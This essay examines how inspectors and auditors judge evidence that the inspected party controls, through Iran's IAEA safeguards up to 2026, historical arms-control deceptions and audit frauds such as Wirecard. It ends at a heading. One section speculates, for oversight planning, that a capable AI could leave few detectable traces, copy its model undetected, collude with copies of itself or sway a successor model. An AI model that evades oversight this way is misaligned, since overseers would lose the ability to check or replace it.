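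An intact seal still has some value as evidence. Johnston and Garcia had seals to practise on and risked nothing if they failed, whereas a state that fails once may start an international crisis. The results are also nearly 30 years old and don't show how well the agency's current seals would do.

Suppose an honest host's seals are always intact, and a cheating host has a probability *q* of opening one without leaving a sign that inspectors notice. An intact seal is then 1/*q* times as likely if the host is honest as if it is cheating, which is 10 times if *q* is 0.1 but only 1.25 times if *q* is 0.8. The agency has to estimate *q* from its own tests, and a host that has found a new way to open seals undetected will know the estimate is too low. If the host's manufacturing is much better than the verifier's, *q* could be close to 1, because these seals depend on random patterns being hard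 to copy.

### Iran from 2021 to the strikes of 2025

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and closer monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement required, in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and places. It also stopped giving notice of new plants as soon as it decided to build them. An older rule had required notice only about 180 days before nuclear material was due. Since then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have not been able to verify anything in the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

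Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. The agency's cameras went on recording in the workshops, but Iran kept the recordings and would hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. A host that holds authenticated recordings can't alter them unnoticed, but it can withhold or destroy them.

In June 2021 an attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. It destroyed one of the agency's four cameras and badly damaged another. Iran took all four down. When inspectors examined them that September, the storage medium from the destroyed camera was missing. The attack could explain its absence, but so could concealment by Iran, so the missing recording was weak evidence for either. Iran also said it was investigating whether the attackers had made use of the cameras, an idea that the agency's head,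 Rafael Grossi, rejected. Iran let the agency install new cameras in December, but inspectors could not reconstruct what had happened in the workshop during the intervening months.

In June 2022 the agency's 35-state Board of Governors criticised Iran for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras that the agency had installed under the 2015 deal, but left in place those required by the basic agreement. Iran allowed a few of the removed cameras back in 2023, but the agency concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it.

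On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. The inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the agency called off the visit. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

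### The war of 2026

After the strikes, 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities were undamaged. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, records that inspectors visited each of the 13 at least once, except for a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. Some later news reports say that inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power plant since the strikes, but that is wrong for the period this report covers.

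Iran did not let inspectors into the damaged sites. In September 2025 it had agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all its declared facilities and material, but cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution asking for information about Iran's uranium.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. The agency has since inspected only the Bushehr nuclear plant, in June and September. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says Iran allows these inspections because Russia, which supplies the plant's fuel, insists on them.

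By November the agency had still not seen the bombed sites or the new plant at Isfahan. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel complex there, but a senior diplomat said its location was unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency has not seen the plant's design plans either.

### What the agency knows about Iran's uranium

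The agency's picture of Iran combines measurements, estimates and gaps:

| Subject | Measured or seen | Inferred | Unknown without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60 per cent | 432.9 kg, verified before the strikes | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, much of it in the Isfahan tunnels | How much there is now, and where |
| All enriched uranium | Earlier inspections of declared stocks | 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | Present size and composition |
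| Centrifuges | No verification in the workshops since February 2021 | No current estimate | How many Iran has, and whether it is making more |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Nothing | Possibly in the tunnels | Location, contents and whether it is operating |
| Bombed sites | Damage and activity in satellite images | Eight facilities affected in June 2025 | What the activity is for |

The 8 kilograms between 432.9 and 440.9 are a small and reasonable extrapolation from Iran's declarations and the plants' past rate of production, but the total describes only one day. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran "maintains" 440.9 kilograms, which the agency can't confirm. At 60 per cent enrichment, that much uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kilograms as a significant quantity, so the stock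 would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Satellites are the main source of evidence outside Iran's control, but Iran can hide work from them by doing it under a roof or underground. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The vehicles might have been removing uranium, clearing rubble or reinforcing the entrance. The agency asked to go in and check, and Iran refused.

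The agency has not said that Iran diverted the uranium. It told Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it would not be able to conclude that there had been *no* diversion. The absence of evidence doesn't change an observer's earlier opinion of Iran, just as a captured scanner doesn't change what the official at the drone plant already believed.

### Why access would not restore the lost record

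If Iran reopened every site tomorrow, inspectors would have to build a new baseline of verified figures from which to resume counting. The agency has asked Iran to begin by reporting what happened to its enriched uranium and updating its descriptions of the damaged plants. The two sides would then agree on how to check these reports, and inspectors would measure whatever they could reach.

The baseline would therefore start from Iran's own account. The agency has published its estimate of the uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, so Iran could easily write a declaration that matches it, but Iran would still have to show inspectors the uranium.

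Suppose it showed inspectors 400 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium and said that bombs had scattered or buried the other 40.9. Those 40.9 kilograms would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. Inspectors could weigh the 400 kilograms precisely. They could also dig through the rubble and test it for uranium, which an explosion spreads but doesn't destroy. But their estimate of the amount there would be far less accurate than a weighing, so a host could exaggerate a real loss to cover a theft.

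Finding all 440.9 kilograms would be better news, especially if the old seals on the containers were intact. A seal keeps working between visits, so if it is genuine and unbroken, inspectors could still rely on the earlier measurement of its container. Electronic seals work unattended for less time, since the main batteries of the model in the 2011 handbook last two years. If a camera lost power during the strikes, the pictures it missed can't be recovered.

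Even if inspectors accounted for the complete stock, they could not rule out that Iran had made more. Iran could have enriched other uranium in the meantime with centrifuges the agency has never counted. To work out how many centrifuges Iran built besides the ones they were shown, inspectors would need its production logs, records of its purchases of special materials and interviews with its staff. Most of that evidence would come from Iran. Comparing it with samples and foreign suppliers' records could expose a false account, as sampling did with North Korea's declaration in 1992, or narrow the range of plausible figures, but it could not replace several years of continuous observation.

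Erickson, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, says that continuity of knowledge is lost once someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras. She notes that outsiders monitoring North Korea now rely on satellite images, airborne traces such as xenon, and seismic data. These can reveal an underground nuclear test but are much less useful for finding a few dozen kilograms of uranium in a tunnel.

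A metal seal and a camera may fail in different ways, but using both doesn't remove the need for inspectors to return, because they have to examine the seal and service the camera. When Iran stopped admitting inspectors, the agency lost the use of both. A live connection to Vienna helps only while the host allows it.

### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran mainly argues that it can't admit inspectors while other countries threaten to bomb the places they would visit. In February 2026 it told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that inspections would conflict with its essential security. It repeated the argument in November, citing the US president's public threats against its nuclear facilities.

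Iran is also worried about leaks and has asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would confuse cause and effect and blame the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran also considers the UN resolutions ordering it to stop enriching uranium invalid, but says it will resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allow.

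Grossi replied in February that Iran's cooperation can't depend on the removal of threats it perceives, and in October he told the UN Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Of the four, only the United States had bombed the sites. The agency has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities.

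Whatever the law requires, a refusal is weaker evidence of cheating when an honest host would also have a reason to refuse. To use invented figures, an observer might think a state is 75 per cent likely to be complying, and that a cheat would refuse inspection 95 per cent of the time. If an honest state in peacetime would refuse only 5 per cent of the time, a refusal would cut the observer's confidence that the state is complying to about 14 per cent. If an honest state under threat of bombing would refuse 60 per cent of the time, confidence would fall only to about 65 per cent. People who disagree about Iran largely disagree about how often an honest state under such a threat would refuse.

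Smaller requests can help separate the two explanations. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at the Iranian atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran, without first visiting the site. A state worried only about inspectors' safety could accept that, but one worried about leaks might not, because design plans could also help an attacker. War began ten days later, which left little time to find out, but in November the agency was still encouraging Iran to consider such gradual steps.

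## What do inspectors learn when the host decides what they see?

Iran has kept inspectors away from most of its sensitive nuclear sites. A host can also let visitors in but choose the date, the route, the interpreter and the people they meet. Governments did some or all of this in the five cases below, and other evidence later contradicted them. Each government had to mislead outsiders about only one town, one disease, a few buildings or a list of weapons.

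### Theresienstadt, June 1944

The SS held Jews in Theresienstadt, a fortress town north of Prague, and deported many of them to be murdered elsewhere. In September 1942, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked to visit. The Germans refused, then agreed in principle, then postponed the visit five times, according to an ICRC history based on its archives. They used the time to clean and decorate the town. In May 1944, they also reduced crowding by deporting about 7,500 people to Auschwitz.

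Maurice Rossel of the ICRC and two Danish officials visited on 23 June. According to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, the organisers had rehearsed the route several times and ordered the prisoners to wear their best clothes and disabled people to stay off the streets. SS officers accompanied Rossel throughout, and he could speak to only one prisoner, Paul Eppstein, the head of the Jewish council. ICRC delegates visiting prisoners of war normally insisted on private interviews, because commanders always knew they were coming and could tidy up.

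Rossel, who had about three months' experience, reported that conditions seemed acceptable. He also wrote that Theresienstadt was a final camp, from which people were not normally sent on. By then the SS had deported more than 60,000 people from there. They deported another 18,000 that autumn and shot Eppstein.

The ICRC history argues that the organisation expected a show and that Rossel saw through it. He wrote that he was astonished by what he saw and that the town had food people couldn't get even in Prague. In one of his 38 photographs, part of a concert audience is looking at the camera instead of the orchestra. The photograph is weak evidence of what Rossel thought, and the ICRC has a stake in the question. Rossel also refused to retract his report when a film director interviewed him in 1979. But the ICRC declined to publish his impressions, partly because it feared Germany would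 use them as propaganda, according to an American official's September 1944 message in Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt*.

The SS would have arranged a pleasant tour whatever happened on other days, so the tour had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Better evidence came from Rudolf Vrba and Alfréd Wetzler, who had escaped from Auschwitz in April and described the gassing of thousands of people brought there from Theresienstadt. News of their account reached Switzerland and London before Rossel's visit. After the war, survivors and the SS's own transport lists confirmed the deportations.

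Unlike Rossel, the Danes knew the names of the roughly 470 Danish Jews in the town and kept asking after them, and the SS sent none of them to Auschwitz. The Danes' persistence probably helped those prisoners more than anything the visitors saw that day.

### Tainted meat in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies blamed a leak from a military laboratory in the city. The American explanation raised the question of whether the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

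Foreigners couldn't enter the city, and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The authorities had acted as if meat were the cause, putting up warning posters and burning uninspected meat at checkpoints. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and described 96 cases. They said that 79 of the patients had caught the disease by eating infected meat, that 64 of those 79 had died, and that the other 17 patients had skin infections. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues thought the doctors had made a plausible case but wanted more evidence.

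They were able to look for it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) pieced the cases together from evidence that the KGB had missed or that officials had kept for another purpose. The Russian government had drawn up a list of 68 dead to compensate their families. The team compared this list with gravestones and interviewed relatives. Two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and tissue hidden from the KGB, and the tissue showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

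Meselson and colleagues then worked out where the bacteria came from:

1. They marked where each of 66 patients had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Fifty-seven fell in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the city's southern edge. Three of the other nine lived in the strip.
2. They extended the line of the strip into the countryside. It ran through six villages where livestock had died of anthrax, the farthest 50 kilometres from the laboratory.
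3. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April, which left only a few days for the release.
4. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. on 2 April. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of reports gave a wind from that direction.

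If bad meat had caused the outbreak, the wind direction when people went to work would not have affected who fell ill. The Soviet account correctly said that animals south of the city had anthrax. But the earliest animal deaths for which the team found a documented diagnosis were in the village of Abramovo on 5 April, a day after the first person fell ill. Residents there said that nobody had caught the disease.

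The study could not establish why none of the known victims was under 24 or what the laboratory had been doing. The release could have been anywhere from a few milligrams to nearly a gram. Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons scientist, later gave an account of the accident, which Infection Control Today attributes to a faulty filter. Scientists have since recovered the bacterium's genome from the preserved tissue.

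The American agencies had been right about the leak more than a decade earlier, but US suspicions of the Soviet Union weren't always correct. In 1981 the US government accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies with a toxin weapon called "yellow rain". Meselson and others later found that the samples were largely bee droppings.

### The declared buildings at Tuwaitha

Inspectors from the IAEA visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, near Baghdad, about twice a year in the 1980s. In practice they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, which was in a handful of the centre's many buildings. David Kay, who led some of the later inspections, wrote that Iraqi escorts had taken visitors along routes that hid the other buildings.

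The inspectors correctly found the declared material in place each time, as late as November 1990. The agency's head of safeguards had called Iraq's cooperation exemplary that year. In other buildings, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. They had also secretly separated a few grams of plutonium.

The inspectors counted Iraq's declared material accurately, but it was a mistake to infer from the count that Iraq had no weapons programme. The count would have been the same with or without secret work nearby, so it provided almost no evidence about whether a programme existed.

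After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council demanded that it let inspectors go anywhere. An Iraqi engineer defected and described the electromagnets. American analysts reportedly found matching traces of uranium on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha. In June inspectors photographed trucks hurrying the magnets away while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. In September inspectors found the programme's documents in Baghdad. When the inspectors refused to give the documents back, Iraqi forces surrounded them in a car park for four days.

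Even this did not reveal everything. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan in 1995, Iraq handed over hundreds of thousands of pages and admitted to a crash plan, begun in 1990, to make a bomb from its inspected reactor fuel. Iraq was already preparing to take that fuel when inspectors counted it in November 1990 and found all of it there.

### Ninety grams in North Korea

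In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a single operation in 1990. It supplied the history and the operating records, and its staff guided the inspectors. But it let the inspectors wipe surfaces in the plant with cloths and take samples of plutonium and waste, which laboratories abroad then analysed.

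Plutonium contains a natural clock. One form of it, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium and sets the clock to zero. After *t* years, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is about

2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

This gives about 5 americium atoms per 100 after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, every speck should have been the same age, but the samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mixture of plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match the mixture in the declared plutonium.

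North Korea could have blended its plutonium to disguise the age of the main stock, but it would have struggled to reach every speck in the corners of the plant. It probably underestimated what the laboratories could detect, since it could have scrubbed the plant more thoroughly or declared three operations from the start.

The samples proved the declaration wrong but did not show how much plutonium was missing. Estimates ran from grams to enough for one or two bombs. Satellite pictures showed two places that might hold waste from earlier work, and that waste could have narrowed the range. North Korea said they were military sites and refused to admit inspectors. In March 1993 it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

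### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government wrote the declaration of its chemical weapons, controlled access to its sites and staff, and could cite the civil war as a reason for delay. Other countries removed and destroyed the declared chemicals.

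The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, never accepted the declaration as complete. Its inspectors found traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared, and Syria amended its account repeatedly. The inspectors had listed 26 unresolved issues since 2014, and 19 were still open in May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They doubted that Assad's government had declared everything, but they didn't know where the rest was.

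After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government offered to help. The OPCW had information about more than 100 locations that might have been involved, besides the 26 already declared. Inspectors found two chemical warfare agents in decaying, buried barrels. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the munitions were the same types as the rockets used in Ghouta and the bombs used in two attacks in 2017, according to Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*.

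In June Syria added a production plant, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites to its declaration. In August inspectors confirmed that the stored items matched the new list and watched the destruction of 42 bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW verification since 2014. Such a match shows that the listed items exist but, like the counts at Tuwaitha, can't show that the list is complete.

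Some of the evidence in Syria is permanently lost. In January 2026 inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to see 75 undeclared cylinders and found that someone had already removed them. The cylinders had reportedly gone to a local scrapyard, according to a Security Council briefing in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons after Assad fell, which may have kept them from extremists but would also have damaged evidence. In October the Syrian foreign minister said his government had supplied more than 100,000 documents, but that the previous government had hidden or destroyed others, Xinhua (2026) reported. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that the declaration will ever be fully accurate, according to Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

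The new government is also a host and decides much of what inspectors see. It has gained from cooperating, since the OPCW restored Syria's voting and other rights in July. Russia, which had backed Assad, told the Security Council in June that the finds needed careful checking before anyone assigned blame, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Checking is reasonable, but the government would have little reason to risk planting dozens of munitions, since the OPCW had already found its predecessor responsible for several attacks. It is harder to rule out that the government might secretly keep something. The OPCW's director-general most recently praised its cooperation on 24 November, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026),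 an article from Syria's state news agency.

### The deceptions nobody has found

These cases can't show how often hosts succeed in deceiving inspectors, because a list of known deceptions leaves out any that remain undetected. Five exposed deceptions would mean five hidden ones if half of all deceptions came to light, but 95 if only one in twenty did.

These cases can also mislead about how deceptions fail. Four of the five governments lost a war or lost power before outsiders learned most of the truth. In the exception, North Korea, outsiders learned that the account was false but not how much plutonium was missing. Perhaps deception seldom lasts longer than the government behind it, or perhaps governments that stay in power keep their secrets and so never appear on the list. The deceivers on the list are also probably less skilful than average.

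A fairer sample would consist of governments whose secrets came out whether or not they had been cheating. When a government falls, investigators can search its archives and sites and compare what they find with what inspectors had concluded. Syria and post-2003 Iraq are examples. Iraq is an imperfect example because suspicion about its weapons was a main reason for the invasion. But the invaders would have searched the country whether or not it had the weapons, and they had strong reason to want to find them.

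### When the inspectors were right

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after nearly four years away. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 places, including 21 it had not inspected before. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that it had found no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

American intelligence agencies had mostly concluded the opposite the previous October. One of their main arguments was that Iraq had tried to buy strong aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges. The inspectors studied Iraqi designs and purchase records and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, as Iraq claimed. Another allegation was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The inspectors compared the documents supporting this allegation with genuine letters from Niger's government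 and found that the documents were forged.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March. Their own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, confirmed the inspectors' conclusion about the nuclear programme when it reported in 2004 that it had found no concerted effort to restart the programme after 1991.

They had far better evidence than their predecessors at Tuwaitha. They could go anywhere without notice, take their own samples of air and water, and compare Iraq's account with foreign suppliers' records. They also knew the old programme's staff and equipment from the inspections of the 1990s. Suppose inspectors with these powers would have found signs of a revived programme four times in five if one existed. Finding none would then have a likelihood ratio of 5, which would raise an observer's confidence that there was no such programme from 50 to 83 per cent.

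Iraq still had some control over the evidence. Many scientists would talk only with a witness or a tape recorder present. Iraq had also destroyed chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it couldn't prove they were gone, and its earlier lies made a true account hard to believe.

Defectors gave both accurate and false accounts. Hussein Kamel said in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which was largely true. Another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence about mobile germ-weapon laboratories that did not exist, and the US government repeated his story to the Security Council. He later admitted making it up.

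South Africa was a more willing host. In 1993 it revealed that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors studied years of records from its enrichment plant and found no sign that any material was missing. South Africa had kept those records to run the plant, long before it expected to show them to anyone. That makes them more credible than records written for inspectors, although the host still supplied them.

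### What would a more capable AI leave behind?

An AI system could not change the rate at which plutonium decays, and an AI-run drone plant would still need aluminium and electricity. Physical traces would remain useful if people could collect and analyse them. But the AI would have information on what every published laboratory method can detect, and perhaps on what some unpublished ones can, so it would be less likely than North Korea to leave revealing specks in the corners. Some breaches might also leave hardly any trace. Copying a finished AI model to another computer, for example, uses very little power and gives off very little heat, unlike training a large one.

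Meselson and colleagues got the Sverdlovsk wind records from an archive in Colorado, whose staff had kept them for reasons unrelated to anthrax. In 1979 the KGB had no reason to think that an airport's weather reports would matter, and it could not have recalled the copies abroad. As a cheap precaution, people could keep recording the weather, river chemistry and electricity use for ordinary purposes, with their own instruments, and store copies in many places. Even a very capable AI might not know which of these records would matter in 20 years. The precaution would fail if people let AI systems run the weather stations and the archives too.

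Abramova and Grinberg could hide their notes and tissue because they worked where the evidence was. A plant run entirely by machines would have no such witnesses. An agreement could require the plant to employ some people who keep their own notebooks and can walk around without an escort. They would be of little use if, like Rossel, they saw only what the managers chose to show them.

Another AI system might defect, especially if its goals differed from the counterparty's and humans could offer it something it wanted. Copies of the same model might all prefer to keep quiet. Humans would also have to decide whether a defector was telling the truth. The United States based part of its case for invading Iraq on the false claims of Curveball, an Iraqi defector. A defector that told humans where to find physical evidence would be more useful than one that only made claims, because they could check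 the evidence themselves.

The nearest equivalent to a change of government would be for humans to replace the AI and have its successor search the old records. The new Syrian authorities were useful because they had access to the old government's sites and archives and had reasons to expose what was there. A successor model could have similar access, but it might not have similar reasons, particularly if the old AI had helped to train it. And humans could try this only if they could still replace the AI they were checking.

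## Why have auditors accepted evidence supplied by the company they were checking?

Company auditors check far more parties than arms inspectors do, and they come back every year. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair, and most of the evidence, such as invoices, contracts and minutes, comes from the company's own files. For some items, the auditor can get evidence from outside the company. If the accounts show €10 million in a bank, the auditor can ask the bank to confirm the balance, which is called an external confirmation.

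The company first signs a letter allowing the bank to answer the auditor. The auditor then looks up the bank's address in a source the company can't alter, sends the request, and receives the reply directly. If the company supplies the address, posts the request or collects the reply, it can write the reply itself, which makes the reply equally likely whether the company's claim is true or false. The auditor also has to know who at the bank is answering, because a bribed clerk can send a false reply on the bank's real letterhead.

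Auditors have often skipped these precautions. Brian Fox, a former auditor, told Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, that he had never checked a bank's address or been told to. Fox founded Confirmation, a company that carries such requests electronically, so he had a reason to stress the old method's weakness, but several large frauds have depended on that weakness.

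### McKesson & Robbins, 1938

McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, reported assets of about $87 million for 1937, of which about $19 million did not exist. The company's president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica, and three of his brothers helped him under false names. They invented a trade in raw drugs, including stocks in Canadian warehouses and customers who owed the company millions.

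The auditors, Price Waterhouse, compared the company's books with its orders, invoices and shipping notices. The records agreed because the brothers had produced them all. The auditors did not inspect the drugs or write to the customers, and the professional rules of the time did not generally require them to. The fraud came out after the company's treasurer began asking about the stocks of drugs in Canada, and Musica shot himself in December 1938.

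The next year the American accountants' institute told its members to watch companies count their stock and to write to customers to confirm what they owed, where practicable. Both steps have been standard in American audits since.

### Parmalat and Peregrine

A rule that auditors must write to outsiders works only if the auditors have the right addresses. Parmalat, an Italian food company, collapsed in 2003 after inventing billions in assets. According to Kahn, it had told its auditors, Grant Thornton, to send a confirmation request to an address that actually belonged to one of its lawyers. A court later convicted the lawyer for his part in the fraud.

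Russell Wasendorf, the head of Peregrine Financial Group, a commodities broker in Iowa, deceived his auditors without an accomplice. He forged the firm's bank statements and gave the bank's address as a post office box he had rented. Auditors who doubted a statement wrote to that address. Wasendorf collected their form, filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed it back. The check failed because the auditors took the bank's address from the statement they were checking.

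In 2011 Peregrine's regulator reportedly received a genuine reply from the bank showing less than $10 million, then a forged one showing more than $200 million, and accepted the second. The fraud ended in 2012, when the regulator began to use Fox's electronic network, which had its own contacts at the bank. About $215 million was missing, and Wasendorf was sentenced to 50 years in prison.

### Wirecard's trustee

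Wirecard, a payments company, was one of Germany's 30 most valuable listed companies when it collapsed in June 2020. It claimed to earn much of its profit in countries where it had no licence to process card payments. Wirecard said three partner firms, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, processed payments in those countries and owed it a share of the fees. It said the firms paid most of this money to a trustee, who held it as security in case customers' payments had to be reversed. By June 2020 the trustee accounts supposedly contained €1.9 billion.

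EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, audited Wirecard for about a decade. It checked cash supposedly held at OCBC Bank in Singapore by asking the trustee, a local firm called Citadelle Corporate Services, rather than the bank. EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. Citing the *Financial Times*, Kahn reports that from 2016 to 2018 EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor Citadelle had ever held such an account there.

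EY nearly discovered this in March 2016, according to documents and testimony described in The Irish Times. It had asked Citadelle to confirm a balance of about €150 million. A Citadelle director, Shan Rajaratnam, replied in writing that the firm had held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries at the end of 2015. EY asked Wirecard to clarify. Wirecard's head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, answered that the reply covered only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", that separate departments at Citadelle handled the two, and that a second confirmation was sure to follow. Citadelle sent one the same day.

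The denial was better evidence than the correction. Suppose, with invented figures, that EY was 95 per cent sure the money existed, that a trustee who held the money would deny it by mistake one time in 50, and that a trustee who was helping to fake it would accidentally reveal the truth one time in five. The denial should then have cut EY's confidence to about 66 per cent. The correction should hardly have raised it, because Wirecard knew about the denial before the correction arrived, and both an honest trustee and a dishonest one would have sent a correction once Wirecard complained. EY could have learned more by insisting that Citadelle authorise the bank to answer.

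Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard executive who is a defendant and the prosecution's chief witness, told the Munich court that in later years he forged bank statements and confirmations in Citadelle's name. He said that Citadelle passed them on to EY. If so, EY got letters from the right sender, but the company it was auditing had written them. Bellenhaus has an interest in helping the prosecutors, but Singapore's police made a similar allegation in 2022, when they announced 14 charges against Rajaratnam for falsifying documents about the accounts between 2015 and 2017.

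### What KPMG could not establish

Journalists at the *Financial Times* had meanwhile found another way to check Wirecard's claims without relying on its evidence. They contacted 34 supposed customers of one of the partners and found signs that much of the business was not real. In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, a rival of EY, to investigate.

KPMG's *Über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020), dated 27 April, reached no conclusion on the main question, whether the partners' revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. KPMG could trace only €85 million of the partners' payments to bank statements, and those statements came from Wirecard Bank, a Wirecard subsidiary. For a further €1 billion or so, its only evidence was the statements of the trustee, Citadelle, which had ended the relationship in late 2019 and no longer answered Wirecard's enquiries.

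Wirecard then moved the accounts to a new trustee, a lawyer's office in the Philippines that Citadelle had recommended. KPMG asked for evidence that Wirecard had checked whether either trustee was reliable, and received none. The board resolution appointing the new trustee was dated three months after the accounts had moved.

Nearly everything KPMG received was an electronic copy that it couldn't authenticate, and some of it arrived months late. Wirecard told KPMG that no formal minutes existed for its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017. Four days before the report came out, EY gave KPMG minutes of those meetings from its own files. KPMG did not have time to test whether these were genuine records that Wirecard had overlooked or documents that someone had written to satisfy the auditor.

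The evidence that did arrive was often consistent. Representatives of two partners described the business much as Wirecard had. KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and its first comparison with the partners' bills found no significant difference. If the business didn't exist, the figures matched only because someone had made sure they did.

KPMG rightly refused to treat the match as proof. It held that it had to trace payments to their source, a stricter standard than an annual audit normally applies. It had seen confirmations that two Philippine banks had apparently sent to EY on 16 and 17 March 2020. It wanted its own replies from the department in each bank that officially handled such requests, but the pandemic delayed them, so KPMG could not judge whether the earlier confirmations were reliable.

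### The banks' answer

In June, EY asked the Bank of the Philippine Islands to look into a document showing that Wirecard had more than €800 million there. The bank replied that the document was bogus and that Wirecard had never been a client, according to Inquirer Business' *BPI, BDO* (2020). The other bank, BDO Unibank, said the same. Both banks had found signs that their employees were involved. The Philippine central bank's governor said that a marketing officer at BDO had fabricated a certificate for EY, and the Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended a junior officer.

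EY refused to approve the accounts for 2019. Within days Wirecard admitted that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. The arrangement had lasted through years of audits, but it ended within about a week after EY asked bank staff with the authority to answer.

EY has said that this was an elaborate international fraud and that even very thorough audits may miss one. The bribery or recruitment of bank employees supports that defence for the spring of 2020. The defence is less convincing for the earlier years, when no bank had confirmed anything to EY.

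### What Wambach found in EY's files

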